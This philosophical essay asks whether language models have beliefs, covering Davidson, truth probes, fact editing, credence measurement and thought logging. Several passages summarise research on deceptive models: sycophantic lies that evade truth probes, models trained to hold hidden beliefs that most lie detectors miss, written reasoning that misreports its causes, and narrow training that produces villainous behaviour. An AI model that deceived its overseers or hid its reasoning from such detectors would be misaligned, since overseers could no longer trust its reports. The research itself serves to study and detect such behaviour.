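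These connections are richer than the words on the screen. However, the same network can recompute the stored numbers from the same transcript, so Birch could say that the transcript and the weights already determine everything the numbers contain. This dispute matters less to an interpretationist, because a conversation can show a stable pattern of beliefs however the system carries information forward.

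Beckmann and Butlin propose two more candidates for the thinker: a persona within one conversation, and a persona that the model takes on across many. Post-training gives a model a default character, usually a helpful assistant, which is far more stable than the roles that a base model improvises. Researchers have found directions in a network's activity that correspond to such characters, and that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave like a villain on unrelated subjects. Attributing beliefs to personas would help with the user who asks for a story and then for directions. The story's narrator treats the bridge as closed and the assistant treats it as open, so a single set of beliefs for the whole conversation would get one of them wrong.

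The choice of what counts as the believer affects how anyone should test for beliefs. If the believer is the model, or a persona that recurs in it, a researcher can learn about it by asking the same question in a hundred new conversations. But if each conversation is a separate believer, conflicting answers would mean that different believers disagree, and each could still be consistent.

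## Tests of belief in language models

Asking a language model whether it believes that a bridge is closed is not much of a test, because it may produce whatever answer suits the conversation. People can mislead us too, and economists get round this by watching how they bet or by paying them for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't spend money, and that it does little except produce text. But researchers can read every number in a network, change any of them, and restart a conversation from exactly the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the network for a representation of truth, meaning some way in which it marks sentences as true or false and uses the marks to work out its output. They propose four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like, each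 of which comes in degrees:

1. *Accuracy.* The marks are mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
2. *Coherence.* The marks are close to consistent, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to sentences built with "not", "and" and "or".
3. *Uniformity.* One way of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
4. *Use.* The marks guide the output in the way that beliefs would.

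Accuracy bears on Davidson's claim that the contents of attitudes can be true or false, and coherence bears on his claim that attitudes come only in networks. None of the conditions directly tests whether a thought gets its content from recombinable parts, as a sentence gets its meaning from its words, so testing that requires separate experiments. A state would count as a belief because of its use, since a desire also has a content that can be true or false. Uniformity mainly helps researchers. If a model tracked truth differently for cities and numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but nobody could easily read them.

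Another reason Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy is that it is much easier to check than whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training, which they considered asking instead. A model trained only on mistaken newspapers might have false beliefs about every bridge in the country, and it would fail the accuracy test. They require accuracy only on easy questions, much as Davidson's interpreter starts with beliefs about rain rather than monetary policy.

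### Training a probe for truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects. About half were true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the rest were false, such as "Rome is the name of a country". A language model read each statement, and the researchers recorded its activity at the end, when it had processed the whole statement. The probe received only this activity, not the statement itself, and output a number between 0 and 1. The researchers adjusted the probe until its numbers were close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. They then tested it on a subject left out of its training, to check that it hadn't just learned to recognise true statements about cities, for example.

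Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30B. Their probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements of scientific fact, depending on the layer. When they negated some of these statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even after they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, the probes correctly classified only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated facts.

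If "not" had no effect on the probes, they would have classified each negated statement the same way as the original, and their accuracy would have fallen from 82 per cent to roughly 18. So the probes were sensitive to negation to some extent, but they were not detecting truth. They may have been responding partly to whether the things named in the sentence usually go together.

Adding negations to the training data would rule out only one of the properties that a probe could track instead of truth. To train a probe, researchers need statements that are clearly true or false and that the model should know about. Among these, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so a probe could get a perfect score by tracking either of those properties.

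An earlier method, published by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2022, needs no labels. It looks for a pattern that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely, so researchers can use sentences whose truth nobody knows, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". But Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too. The pattern again need not be truth, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent.

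### Results on newer models

The failure on negations led other researchers to build better probes. *Truth is universal* describes one that separates simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure more to the models than to the probes. They trained simple probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the subjects with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-3.1-8B, on five with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of that model trained to follow instructions.

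Bao and colleagues measured their probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one. A probe can therefore beat chance and still rank many pairs wrongly. Bao and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the probes invent the distinction themselves. With statements about animals, the probes scored 1.0 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights. Probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though on several subjects they did better with "and".

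The result also depends on which layer researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain statements are nearly perfect on them from the fourth layer on. But from the fourth layer to the tenth, the same probes score close to 0 on negations, and they get both right only from the middle layers. Perhaps the early layers represent the link between Paris and France, and later layers process the "not". This can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used layers near the end of the network. Bao and colleagues' explanation, that older models track truth less consistently, fits it better.

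*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained in 2023, to check whether probes succeed just by picking up on wording. One probe, trained on comparisons of numbers, sorted correct Spanish translations from incorrect ones with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 49 per cent for a classifier given only the wording. This is impressive, since numbers and Spanish have little in common. However, someone who believes that seven is larger than two should also believe that two is smaller than seven, and a probe trained on sentences with "larger than" was right about only 7 per cent of sentences with "smaller than" in a model with 13 billion weights, and 55 per cent in one with 70 billion.

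*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a case in which models have the right information but do not use it. Before post-training, OLMo 2 and Apertus answered poorly about negated statements of which country a city is in, and a probe trained on plain statements got the negated ones backwards. But probes could find the right verdict elsewhere in the same activity, so the network had already combined the fact with the "not". After training on example answers, the models answered well, and the probe trained on plain statements also got the negated ones right. On Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, the models had accuracy without much use before post-training. Post-training may therefore give a model something more like a belief without teaching it any new facts about cities.

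Once a model has a consistent direction for truth, the direction seems to survive further training. *Social Priors* (2026) took one from Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 versions of the model that had received different further training. AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. These scores overstate how well the probe can check a particular belief. At a threshold that let through only 1 per cent of false statements, the probe typically recognised only half of the true ones.

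### Models that output what they don't believe

A person who lies by saying that a closed bridge is open still believes that it is closed, so a good test of belief should give the same result whether or not the subject is being honest. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this with Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all of these kinds of examples together did well on each of them. Post-training had also moved the direction for sycophantic lying further from the other directions for truth, which is a problem for such tests because people talk to post-trained models.

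In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict their outputs. Detectors that read a model's internal activity or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models when a prompt merely told the model to lie, but they did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning did well. Its accuracy was 82 per cent, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Tests of belief are hard to check because we need a model whose beliefs we already know, and we can know them only by relying on some other test.

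Researchers also need to show that the model uses what the probe finds. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, shifted its activity from the "true" side of their direction to the "false" side, and checked whether the answer changed. Herrmann and Levinstein want to see effects beyond the words "true" and "false". Suppose researchers push the activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then ask what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was relying on that belief to give advice. No one has a general test of this kind, because a belief's effects depend on what the believer wants. For example, more accurate beliefs help a model give better directions if it is honest, but tell more convincing lies if it is deceptive.

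### Whether false outputs show that a model has no beliefs

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) treats language models' false statements as evidence that the models don't represent truth at all. It distinguishes two problems. The *truth source problem* is that nobody marks the training text as true or false, and some of it is wrong. For example, the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains appears more often than the correction. The *truth representation problem* is that a model represents the meanings of tokens, but only whole propositions can be true or false. The paper argues that the second problem would remain even if every sentence in the training text were true. In its main examples, a model makes up something that appears nowhere in its training text, so errors in that text can't be the explanation. The paper proposes building basic propositions into the vectors the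 network starts with.

The distinction is useful, but a false output can have several causes. The model may have a false belief, it may have no belief and guess, or it may represent the truth but fail to use it. The paper's argument holds only if the third explanation is ruled out, but OLMo 2 and Apertus before post-training seem to represent the truth without using it. A network that takes in tokens can also represent things other than tokens, as Othello-GPT's record of the board shows.

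The argument is stronger against the idea that models have a *general* representation of truth that governs what they output. A probe that recognises only half of the true statements at a strict threshold, or that fails on sycophantic lies, has not found such a representation. Chalmers, whom the paper criticises for playing down the problem, thinks that a model's repeatedly giving the same wrong answer suggests a false belief, but that a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question may have no definite belief. We could describe the second model as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes people who are "in between" believing something and not believing it.

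### Changing one fact and following the consequences

If beliefs come in networks, changing one of them should change others. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to do this to a language model called GPT-J by altering the network itself:

1. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris".
2. They ran it again but scrambled its activity for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer produced "Paris".
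3. They put back the original activity one place at a time to see where this restored "Paris". Apart from the very end of the network, where the output is already settled, certain places in the middle layers made the most difference.
4. They adjusted the network there until it produced "Rome".

The edited model also gave some answers that nobody had trained into it, such as advising people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. We would expect this if the researchers had changed a belief. But Chalmers lists results that suggest otherwise. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Such edits also seem to apply to words rather than concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately.

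Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would surely name it if asked about towers in Rome. But these edits are crude. If a surgeon changed a few connections in a Parisian's brain so that she sent tourists looking for the tower to Rome, she might still list it among the sights of Paris, and we wouldn't conclude that she had never had a belief about it. The failure shows that GPT-J did not store the fact in one place that every relevant answer drew on, but it doesn't rule out that several connected states together made up the belief.

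A fairer test, which doesn't require altering the model's internals, is to tell the model something new and see how its other answers change. Frankish's questions about Balzac's wedding were similar, except that the model supplied the fact itself. The results of such tests are mixed. Millière and Buckner describe models that solve advanced mathematics competition problems but fail on a slightly altered version of an easy puzzle, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model that fails on the altered version was probably relying on the pattern of the familiar one. But these findings quickly become outdated, and a model's failure on a particular puzzle is little evidence about later models.

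### Measuring degrees of belief

People believe some things more firmly than others. A commuter might be 70 per cent confident that the bridge is closed. To get her to report this honestly, we can ask her for a number *x* and promise to pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the bridge is closed and 1 − *x*² dollars if it isn't. If she reports 0.7, she can expect to receive 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51, or 79 cents. If she reports 0.5, she can expect 75 cents, and if she reports 1, 70 cents. She does best by reporting what she really thinks, but this gives her a reason to be honest only if she wants the money.

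The philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street examined three ways of measuring a language model's credences without payment and found all of them unreliable. Millière and Buckner summarise Keeling and Street's objections.

One way to test a language model's beliefs is to ask how confident it is in a claim. But the model generates its words partly at random, so its answer may be "80 per cent" one time and "60 per cent" the next, with no change in anything we would call its confidence.

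Another test is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The result depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Suppose a model is asked whether a bridge is open or closed, and at a temperature of 1 it answers "closed" 80 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the same model will answer "closed" about 94 per cent of the time, and at a temperature of 2 about 67 per cent. The user chooses the temperature, and it would be odd if lowering it made the model more confident that the bridge is closed.

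A temperature of 1 is arguably the natural setting, because it leaves the network's own probabilities unchanged. But counting answers at that temperature is only a slow way to estimate probabilities that we could read directly from the network. Reading them directly is the remaining method, and Keeling and Street object that it confuses the probability of a word with a credence in a proposition. After "The bridge is", a model might give "closed" a probability of 0.4, "shut" 0.3 and "open" 0.2. We can't take 0.4 as its credence that the bridge is closed, because "shut" means the same thing. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings doesn't solve the problem, since they also depend on style and on whether the text is a news report or a story.

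Because of these objections, we can't read a credence directly off a model's output. Models may still have credences, since a person's choice of words is also a poor guide to how confident she is. Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of credence in the 1920s, measured it by what people would choose to do. Herrmann and Levinstein thought this would not work for models that only produce text. The method is more promising now that developers build agents. For example, we can see how long a detour an agent planning a delivery will accept to avoid a bridge that might be closed.

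### Recombining parts and binding them together

A truth probe classifies a whole sentence, supplied by the researcher, as true or false. If the sentence is "The bridge is closed", the probe does not show whether the network represents the bridge and being closed as separate parts that it could use in other thoughts. To test this, researchers have to control what is in a network's training data, which is impossible with a model trained on much of the internet. They therefore train networks on small artificial languages and hold back some combinations of words for testing.

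Millière and Buckner distinguish two kinds of test. In *lexical generalization*, a word appears in the training examples in only one position, say as the subject of a sentence, and the network has to handle it as the object. In *structural generalization*, the network has to handle a new kind of sentence, such as one with phrases nested more deeply than in any training example. Standard networks are nearly perfect at the lexical tests, but Yao and Koller found in 2022 that they failed almost completely at the structural ones. Researchers later attributed some of this failure to quirks in how the tests encoded their answers, and the networks improved considerably once the quirks were removed.

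The lexical tests are closer to Evans's recombination requirement, which is about putting familiar concepts into familiar patterns. The structural tests bear on the further claim that there is no limit to the sentences we can understand. A creature that cannot think deeply nested thoughts could still have beliefs.

An older dispute lies behind these experiments. Anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either can't explain this or explain it only by implementing a system of symbols and rules, in which case the network itself adds nothing to the explanation.

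In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, so that it had to learn how to work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It became as accurate as people at following new instructions, and it made some of the same mistakes. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations, that its success depended on which label went with which meaning, and that it couldn't repeat an action more times than it had in training. They call its performance sophisticated pattern matching. The critics are right if the standard is a perfect system of rules, but people don't meet that standard either. The failure with extra repetitions is more damaging than the others, because someone who understands "twice" and "three times" would also understand "five times".

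A thinker must have the parts of a thought and also combine them correctly. Suppose a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France. If its activity represents only *Greg*, *Maria*, *Italy* and *France*, it would be the same for a text in which Greg lives in France and Maria lives in Italy. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models solve this problem by adding a kind of tag to each item. The vectors for "Greg" and "Italy" carry matching tags, and those for "Maria" and "France" carry a different matching pair.

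With Stuart Russell, Feng and Steinhardt then used the tags to read whole propositions out of a model. One probe finds the names in the model's activity, another finds the countries, and a third checks which name and country have matching tags. The researchers can then work out that the model represents Greg as living in Italy, without training a probe for that proposition. This is the best evidence so far that some of a language model's states have the structure of a proposition. But it covers only a few types of fact stated in a short text, and it doesn't show whether the model believes the text or is just keeping track of a story.

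In another experiment, from 2025, a network learned to follow chains of assignments in simple programs, where one variable takes its value from another, which takes its own from a third. At first it relied on shallow shortcuts, but it later learned a general method that worked for any variables and values. So networks of this type can learn to operate on structure alone. It is less clear whether large models do this with ordinary beliefs. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that large models can form a general mechanism for judging whether an argument is valid, but that stored knowledge about the subject sometimes overrides it.

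### Logging what a system thinks

Chalmers wants to combine methods like these into what he calls *propositional interpretability*, which explains a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. His long-term goal is *thought logging*, in which a second system would keep a running list of the first system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A fuller log would also include the system's reasons for each entry.

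No log of attitudes could be complete, because anyone who believes that the bridge is closed arguably also believes that the bridge is closed or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time or the most important ones.

None of the current methods comes close to this:

- Fact editing and ordinary truth probes deal with one proposition at a time, and researchers have to choose it in advance. They could never turn up a belief that nobody had thought of looking for.
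- Sparse autoencoders don't have that limitation. The largest one applied to Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million units, of which about 100 are active at any moment, so researchers could log the active ones as the model runs. But most of what they find is concepts. Just under half of the units seem to have a clear meaning, and the one for the Golden Gate Bridge also responds to other bridges.
- A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences, but it often misreports what led to the answer.

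Chalmers suggests joining the concepts that autoencoders find with the binding tags to form propositions. The log would still not record the model's attitudes to those propositions, such as belief or desire. A probe trained on true and false statements can at best find something like belief, and nobody knows how to train a probe to find goals, because there is no list of a model's goals to check it against.

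His "generalized" attitudes make this project easier to start, because the entries in the log don't presuppose a mind. They also include states that don't have the form of a sentence but can still be accurate or inaccurate, such as a mouse's internal map of its surroundings. But even a thermostat could have a correct log of generalized attitudes, so to make a claim about belief we would still have to say which entries meet a stricter standard, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's.

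### Inconsistency in people

Nobody's beliefs are perfectly coherent, and Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a model's be coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. They also find it hard to work out which cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers, but easy to test a rule of the same form about underage drinking. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models show the same effects, and are less confident on the problems that take people longer.

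This refutes the argument that a system that makes such mistakes can't have beliefs. But it is only weak evidence that models have beliefs, because a model trained on human writing could reproduce people's mistakes without having the states that cause them in people.

Some of the tests are also stricter than those we apply to people. We call a person consistent when her answers and actions fit together. Nobody has trained a probe on brain scans of people reading plain statements and then required it to work on negations. If such a probe failed, we would blame the probe or conclude that the brain handles "not" in a different place. So when a probe fails on a model that answers correctly, we shouldn't count the failure as inconsistency in the model's beliefs. A fair comparison with people would use the model's answers and, if it is an agent, its actions.

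People are mostly inconsistent where thinking is hard, as with probability, or where they have a motive to deceive themselves, but a model may give contradictory answers about a simple fact because a user reworded the question. Davidson would say that this makes it harder to tell what the supposed belief is.

### How much each result matters on each view

The same result can count as evidence of belief on one view and be irrelevant on another. For example, before its post-training, OLMo 2 answered poorly on negated statements, although probes could find the right verdict on them. An interpretationist goes by the answers and concludes that the model had no such belief. A representationalist can say that the model represented the facts, but would want an intervention to show that it used this representation before calling it a belief.

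Suppose that a model's answers about bridges are stable across hundreds of rewordings, and that it plans routes accordingly, but researchers can find no single direction for truth in its network. For an interpretationist, this behavior is close to the best possible evidence of belief. Representationalists would have to keep looking, perhaps for several states that together play the role of the belief. They would have reason to deny the belief only if the answers had no common cause, as in Block's machine. Evidence of binding matters a great deal to anyone who thinks beliefs are made up of concepts, but very little to a follower of Stalnaker, who thinks the content of a belief is just a set of possibilities.

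Davidson would have little interest in probes, because his interpreter works from behaviour. He would look for a model that finds out it was wrong about the barrier, withdraws its claim, and changes what it had said about the traffic and the ferry without being asked. He would also require the model's words to have the right history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would likewise say that a network could sort sentences into true and false without meaning anything by them, if its marks only tracked patterns in what people write.

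Philosophers who tie belief to the particular workings of human minds would give the most weight to patterns of error that models share with humans, such as those Lampinen and colleagues found. They would also want to know whether similar mechanisms produce the errors in both. On their view, a model that makes human mistakes for the same reasons humans do might be a better candidate for having beliefs than a perfectly coherent model.

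## The argument that having a language suffices for thought

All this testing would be unnecessary if using a language were enough for thinking, because language models plainly produce language. Davidson is well known for tying thought to language, but he made two claims about them that are easy to confuse:

- *Thought requires language.* Nothing without a language has thoughts.
- *Language requires thought.* Nothing without thoughts has a language.

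An argument that a machine thinks because it talks must assume that language requires thought. The converse, that thought requires language, would imply that a thermostat, which has no language, has no thoughts. It would not imply that a talking machine thinks, just as someone can own a boat, which sailing requires, and never sail.

Davidson opens "Thought and Talk" (1975) by calling it evident that speaking depends on thinking. In that paper and in "Rational Animals" (1982), he put most of his effort into arguing for the less obvious claim that thought requires language, which implies that dogs don't think.

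### Davidson's argument that thought requires language

Davidson (1975) claims that a creature has no thoughts at all unless it can express many thoughts and can interpret what others say. This is less extreme than it sounds, because he doesn't hold that thinking is just talking silently to oneself, or that we can't think what we can't say.

His argument about the dog and the oak tree does not establish this. Davidson himself says that it suggests only that there can't be much thought without language. In "Rational Animals" he therefore gives a further argument:

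1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has a language.

Davidson defends step 2 by appealing to surprise, as with the person who expected a dragon in the closet. To be surprised, she has to believe that her earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Having any belief requires having many others, and Davidson thinks nobody could have that many without sometimes being surprised in this way. He does not require thinkers to monitor every thought they have.

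In defence of step 3, he says that the concept of belief is the concept of a state that can be true or false, so a creature with that concept understands that the world may differ from what anyone believes. People who talk to each other clearly understand this. If the commuter says that the bridge is closed and her neighbour disagrees, they must be considering the same proposition about a world they share. Ludwig adds that interpreters constantly need the idea of error, because a speaker often seems more rational if we suppose she has made a mistake. When the commuter turns back from an open bridge, for instance, her behaviour makes more sense if we suppose she wrongly believes it is closed.

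But step 3 says that a creature can get the concept of belief *only* if it has a language. Davidson admits he doesn't know how to show this, and offers his comparison with triangulation in surveying instead of a proof. Ludwig points out that a creature might recognise another's mistake without sharing a language with it, for example by seeing it search for food in the wrong place. He also argues that even if the concept of error is useful only in communication, a thinker might need only the ability to communicate, even if it has never used that ability.

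We can often explain what animals do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Davidson accepts that this justifies the practice but denies that it shows animals have beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might do best to suppose that a missile wanted to destroy a plane and believed it could do so by moving as it did. He would be wrong, since the missile moves that way only because its builders had that desire and those beliefs. Davidson concedes that animals are a harder case, because they behave much more like people than missiles do and we often have no better way to explain what they do.

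The philosopher Donald Weiss described an even harder case. Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet, hatches on Earth and grows up alone and without language while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal, but he can't hammer it into shape as he expected to. He tries again, paces about, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss concludes that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that Arthur has beliefs if he is surprised, but complains that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements begs the question. That may be so, but Arthur acts as we would expect of someone who had found out that he was wrong, and he has never communicated with anyone. Davidson gives no reason to deny that Arthur is surprised except the theory that the story is meant to test.

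### Evidence from infants and animals

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the three steps, but denies that all the steps are true. She distinguishes three things that "concept of belief" could mean:

- A *robust* concept includes an understanding that people can have false beliefs, and of what leads them to have them. Psychologists test for it by asking a child, for example, where someone will look for a toy that has been in a different place since she left the room.
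- A *deflationary* concept is just an understanding that the world may not be as one takes it to be.
- An *intermediate* concept is an ability to attribute states that represent the world to oneself and others, perhaps without understanding that such states can be false.

Most developmental psychologists think children lack the robust concept until about age four. But children of two and three say things like "I want the green monkey!" and "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they have desires and beliefs. If they do, and Davidson means the robust concept, step 2 is false. Some psychologists think children have the robust concept much earlier. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants, in a test without words, seemed to expect a person to act on a false belief. If these psychologists are right, step 3 is false instead, because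 infants that young have hardly any language.

Young children also raise a problem for the claim that language requires thought. If a talking two-year-old lacks the concept of belief, and nobody can have beliefs without it, then she has a language but no thoughts. Davidson could not accept that result, so he can't have meant a robust concept of belief. Roskies finds no evidence in his writing that he did.

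His remarks about surprise fit the deflationary concept better, but infants seem capable of surprise too. In 1992 Karen Wynn put a toy behind a screen while five-month-olds watched, and then added a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Researchers have found similar reactions in monkeys. Roskies concludes that creatures without language can be surprised and that step 3 is therefore false. She suggests that an infant could do this without words by forming an image of the toys behind the screen, comparing the image with what it then sees, and trusting its eyes over the image.

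Davidson could reply that looking longer shows that an infant's expectation failed, but not that the infant noticed its own mistake. He thinks that being startled, unlike being surprised, requires no beliefs. The algorithm that trains a language model also detects failed predictions, and nobody would say that it has the idea of error. This reply has some force against the looking-time experiments, but Davidson would then need to say what a believer must have that infants lack and talking two-year-olds have.

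The intermediate concept doesn't clearly require language either. Brian Hare and colleagues found in 2000 that low-ranking chimpanzees approached food near a dominant animal only when it could not see the food, so they seem to keep track of what others see. Roskies has not found compelling evidence that animals also attribute beliefs to each other, which might require language. But she also finds no argument in Davidson that a creature must be able to attribute beliefs before it can have any. Having beliefs about beliefs seems to presuppose having beliefs, so we would expect the ability to have beliefs to come first.

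According to Roskies, Davidson's argument is persuasive because readers switch between two meanings of "concept of belief". Step 2 is plausible if the concept is deflationary and step 3 if it is robust, but the conclusion follows only if both steps use the same concept. She acknowledges that the infants in the 2005 study may have had only forerunners of real beliefs about other people, and that newer work by the psychologist Susan Carey questions how to interpret some of the experiments. The best single reason to doubt that belief requires a robust concept of belief is still the two-year-old who says where she thinks the ball is, and that example doesn't depend on these experiments.

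Roskies thinks that symbols can extend what a creature can think. Researchers taught some chimpanzees to use tokens for "same" and "different". Those chimpanzees could then classify relations between objects as well as the objects themselves, while untrained chimpanzees failed to learn to classify relations. If symbols help in this way, some abstract thoughts may require something like language, but that is a much weaker claim than Davidson's, which is that all thoughts require language.

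### Whether Davidson denied that animals think

On a more charitable reading, Davidson only doubted whether we could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. In "Problems in the Explanation of Action" he writes that we don't need beliefs or intentions to explain why monkeys cry out when there is danger, but adds that he is not arguing that the monkeys have none. In "Thought and Talk" he calls his view a proposal that we need not accept. On this reading, we can go on saying that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, because this helps us predict what the dog will do, but we will never know whether it is literally true.

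This reading fits Davidson's caution about his argument but not his thesis. "Rational Animals" says plainly that a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language. More accurately, he denied that animals think and admitted that he had not proved it. The sceptical reading also conflicts with his principle that what we could not interpret is not thought, which rules out a dog having thoughts that nobody could ever confirm.

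Scepticism about animal beliefs would also be hard to limit to animals. If we can't confirm what a dog believes because many sets of beliefs fit its behaviour, we have a similar problem with people, since Davidson accepts that more than one interpretation can fit everything a speaker says and does.

If Davidson denied that thought is possible without language, his view implies that a robot that never speaks has no thoughts. If he was only a sceptic, such a robot might have thoughts that nobody can confirm. Neither reading gives a reason to think that a robot that does speak has thoughts.

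### Why speaking requires thinking

Davidson uses the sentence "The candle is out" to explain why speaking depends on thinking. Someone who says this in English must intend to produce words that are true if and only if a particular candle is out at that moment, and she must believe that the sounds she makes will be words of this kind. A fluent speaker pays no attention to these intentions and beliefs, but Davidson says that without them she would not be speaking English, and that without any thoughts like them she would not be speaking at all. A doll that plays a recording of the sentence isn't speaking English.

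Radical interpretation assumes the same connection, because it starts with the sentences that Kurt holds true, and to hold a sentence true is to have a belief. Davidson thinks that thought and language each require the other and that neither fully explains the other.

### Two senses of having a language

If language requires thought, it is tempting to argue as follows:

1. Whatever has a language thinks.
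2. Language models have a language.
3. So language models think.

Whether this is a good argument depends on what it means to have a language. In "The Second Person" Davidson describes a language as an abstract object made up of words, rules for combining them, and the meanings assigned to the results. It can exist even if nobody speaks it. A person speaks French if the sounds she makes have the shapes of French sentences and the meanings that French gives to those shapes. A system might produce the right shapes without meaning anything by them.

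Suppose that to have a language is to *mean what one says*, as the person talking about the candle does. Step 1 is then true, because nobody can mean something without having thoughts. But we can't establish step 2 just by reading a model's output. We would have to show that when the model outputs "The bridge is closed", it means to say something about the bridge. Showing that would already show that the model has thoughts, so the argument would add nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept a premise much like step 1 but would reject step 2. Cappelen and Dever's starting point, that ChatGPT answers questions, has the same problem.

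If having a language means *producing apt, well-formed sentences*, step 2 is true of current models, at least over a very wide range of subjects. But step 1 is then a substantial claim, which the candle example does not support. Davidson rejected it when he discussed Turing's test, since he held that a machine could give apt answers in faultless English and mean nothing by them. Someone who uses "having a language" for meaning something by one's sentences in step 1 and for merely producing them in step 2 makes the same kind of mistake that Roskies finds in Davidson's own argument. Inherited meaning does not justify the move from producing sentences to meaning something by them, since a road sign has inherited meaning too.

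### From apt sentences to thought

If having a language means producing sentences, the argument needs a reason to think that nothing could produce such sentences without thinking. Descartes offered one in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He thought that a machine would need a separate mechanism for every occasion on which it acted, and that no machine could contain enough of them to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. He thought reason could be used on any occasion, so he concluded that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever people said must have reason.

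Descartes was right that a stock of separate replies would not be enough, as the impossible size of Block's machine illustrates. But he considered only two possibilities, a collection of special mechanisms and a reasoning mind. A trained network is a third, because it uses the same weights for every topic. His argument supports the conclusion that a system which talks sensibly about almost anything has some general method for working out what to output, but it does not settle whether that method amounts to reasoning. The tags that link "Greg" with "Italy" are probably part of such a method.

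Davidson thought that apt answers must draw on somebody's knowledge, but that it could be the programmer's. For a language model, it could be the knowledge of the many people who wrote the training text. This explains well how a model can output that Paris is the capital of France, but less well how it can answer a question that nobody has considered before. Suppose a user invents a town with five bridges, describes where they are and which are closed, and asks for a route from the mill to the church. No writer of the training text knew the answer. If a model gives correct routes for one invented town after another, it must be working them out from the descriptions.

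So a language model is not much like the missile, whose builders knew what it was meant to do and designed its movements accordingly. Nobody designed the route across the invented town. This is a good argument that the model represents the town's layout and uses it, though interventions on the network would test this more directly. But it is not enough to show that the model has beliefs. A satellite navigation device also works out routes nobody has planned, and few people think it has beliefs about roads.

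Philosophers who accept a conceptual role account can draw a stronger conclusion. A system that uses "closed" aptly has to get from "The bridge is closed" to "Nobody can drive across it", and must not go on to say that the bridge is open. If having a concept consists in making such connections, then a system that makes enough of them has the concept, and producing sentences in the right order comes close to being thought, rather than just a sign of it. The account has trouble connecting sentences to particular bridges, and it also has trouble with belief. A model can produce well-connected sentences for closing a bridge and then for keeping it open, if asked for the best case for each. A human debater can do this too, but she also has her own view about the bridge. Skill with inferences may therefore show that a system has concepts without showing that it believes anything it outputs.

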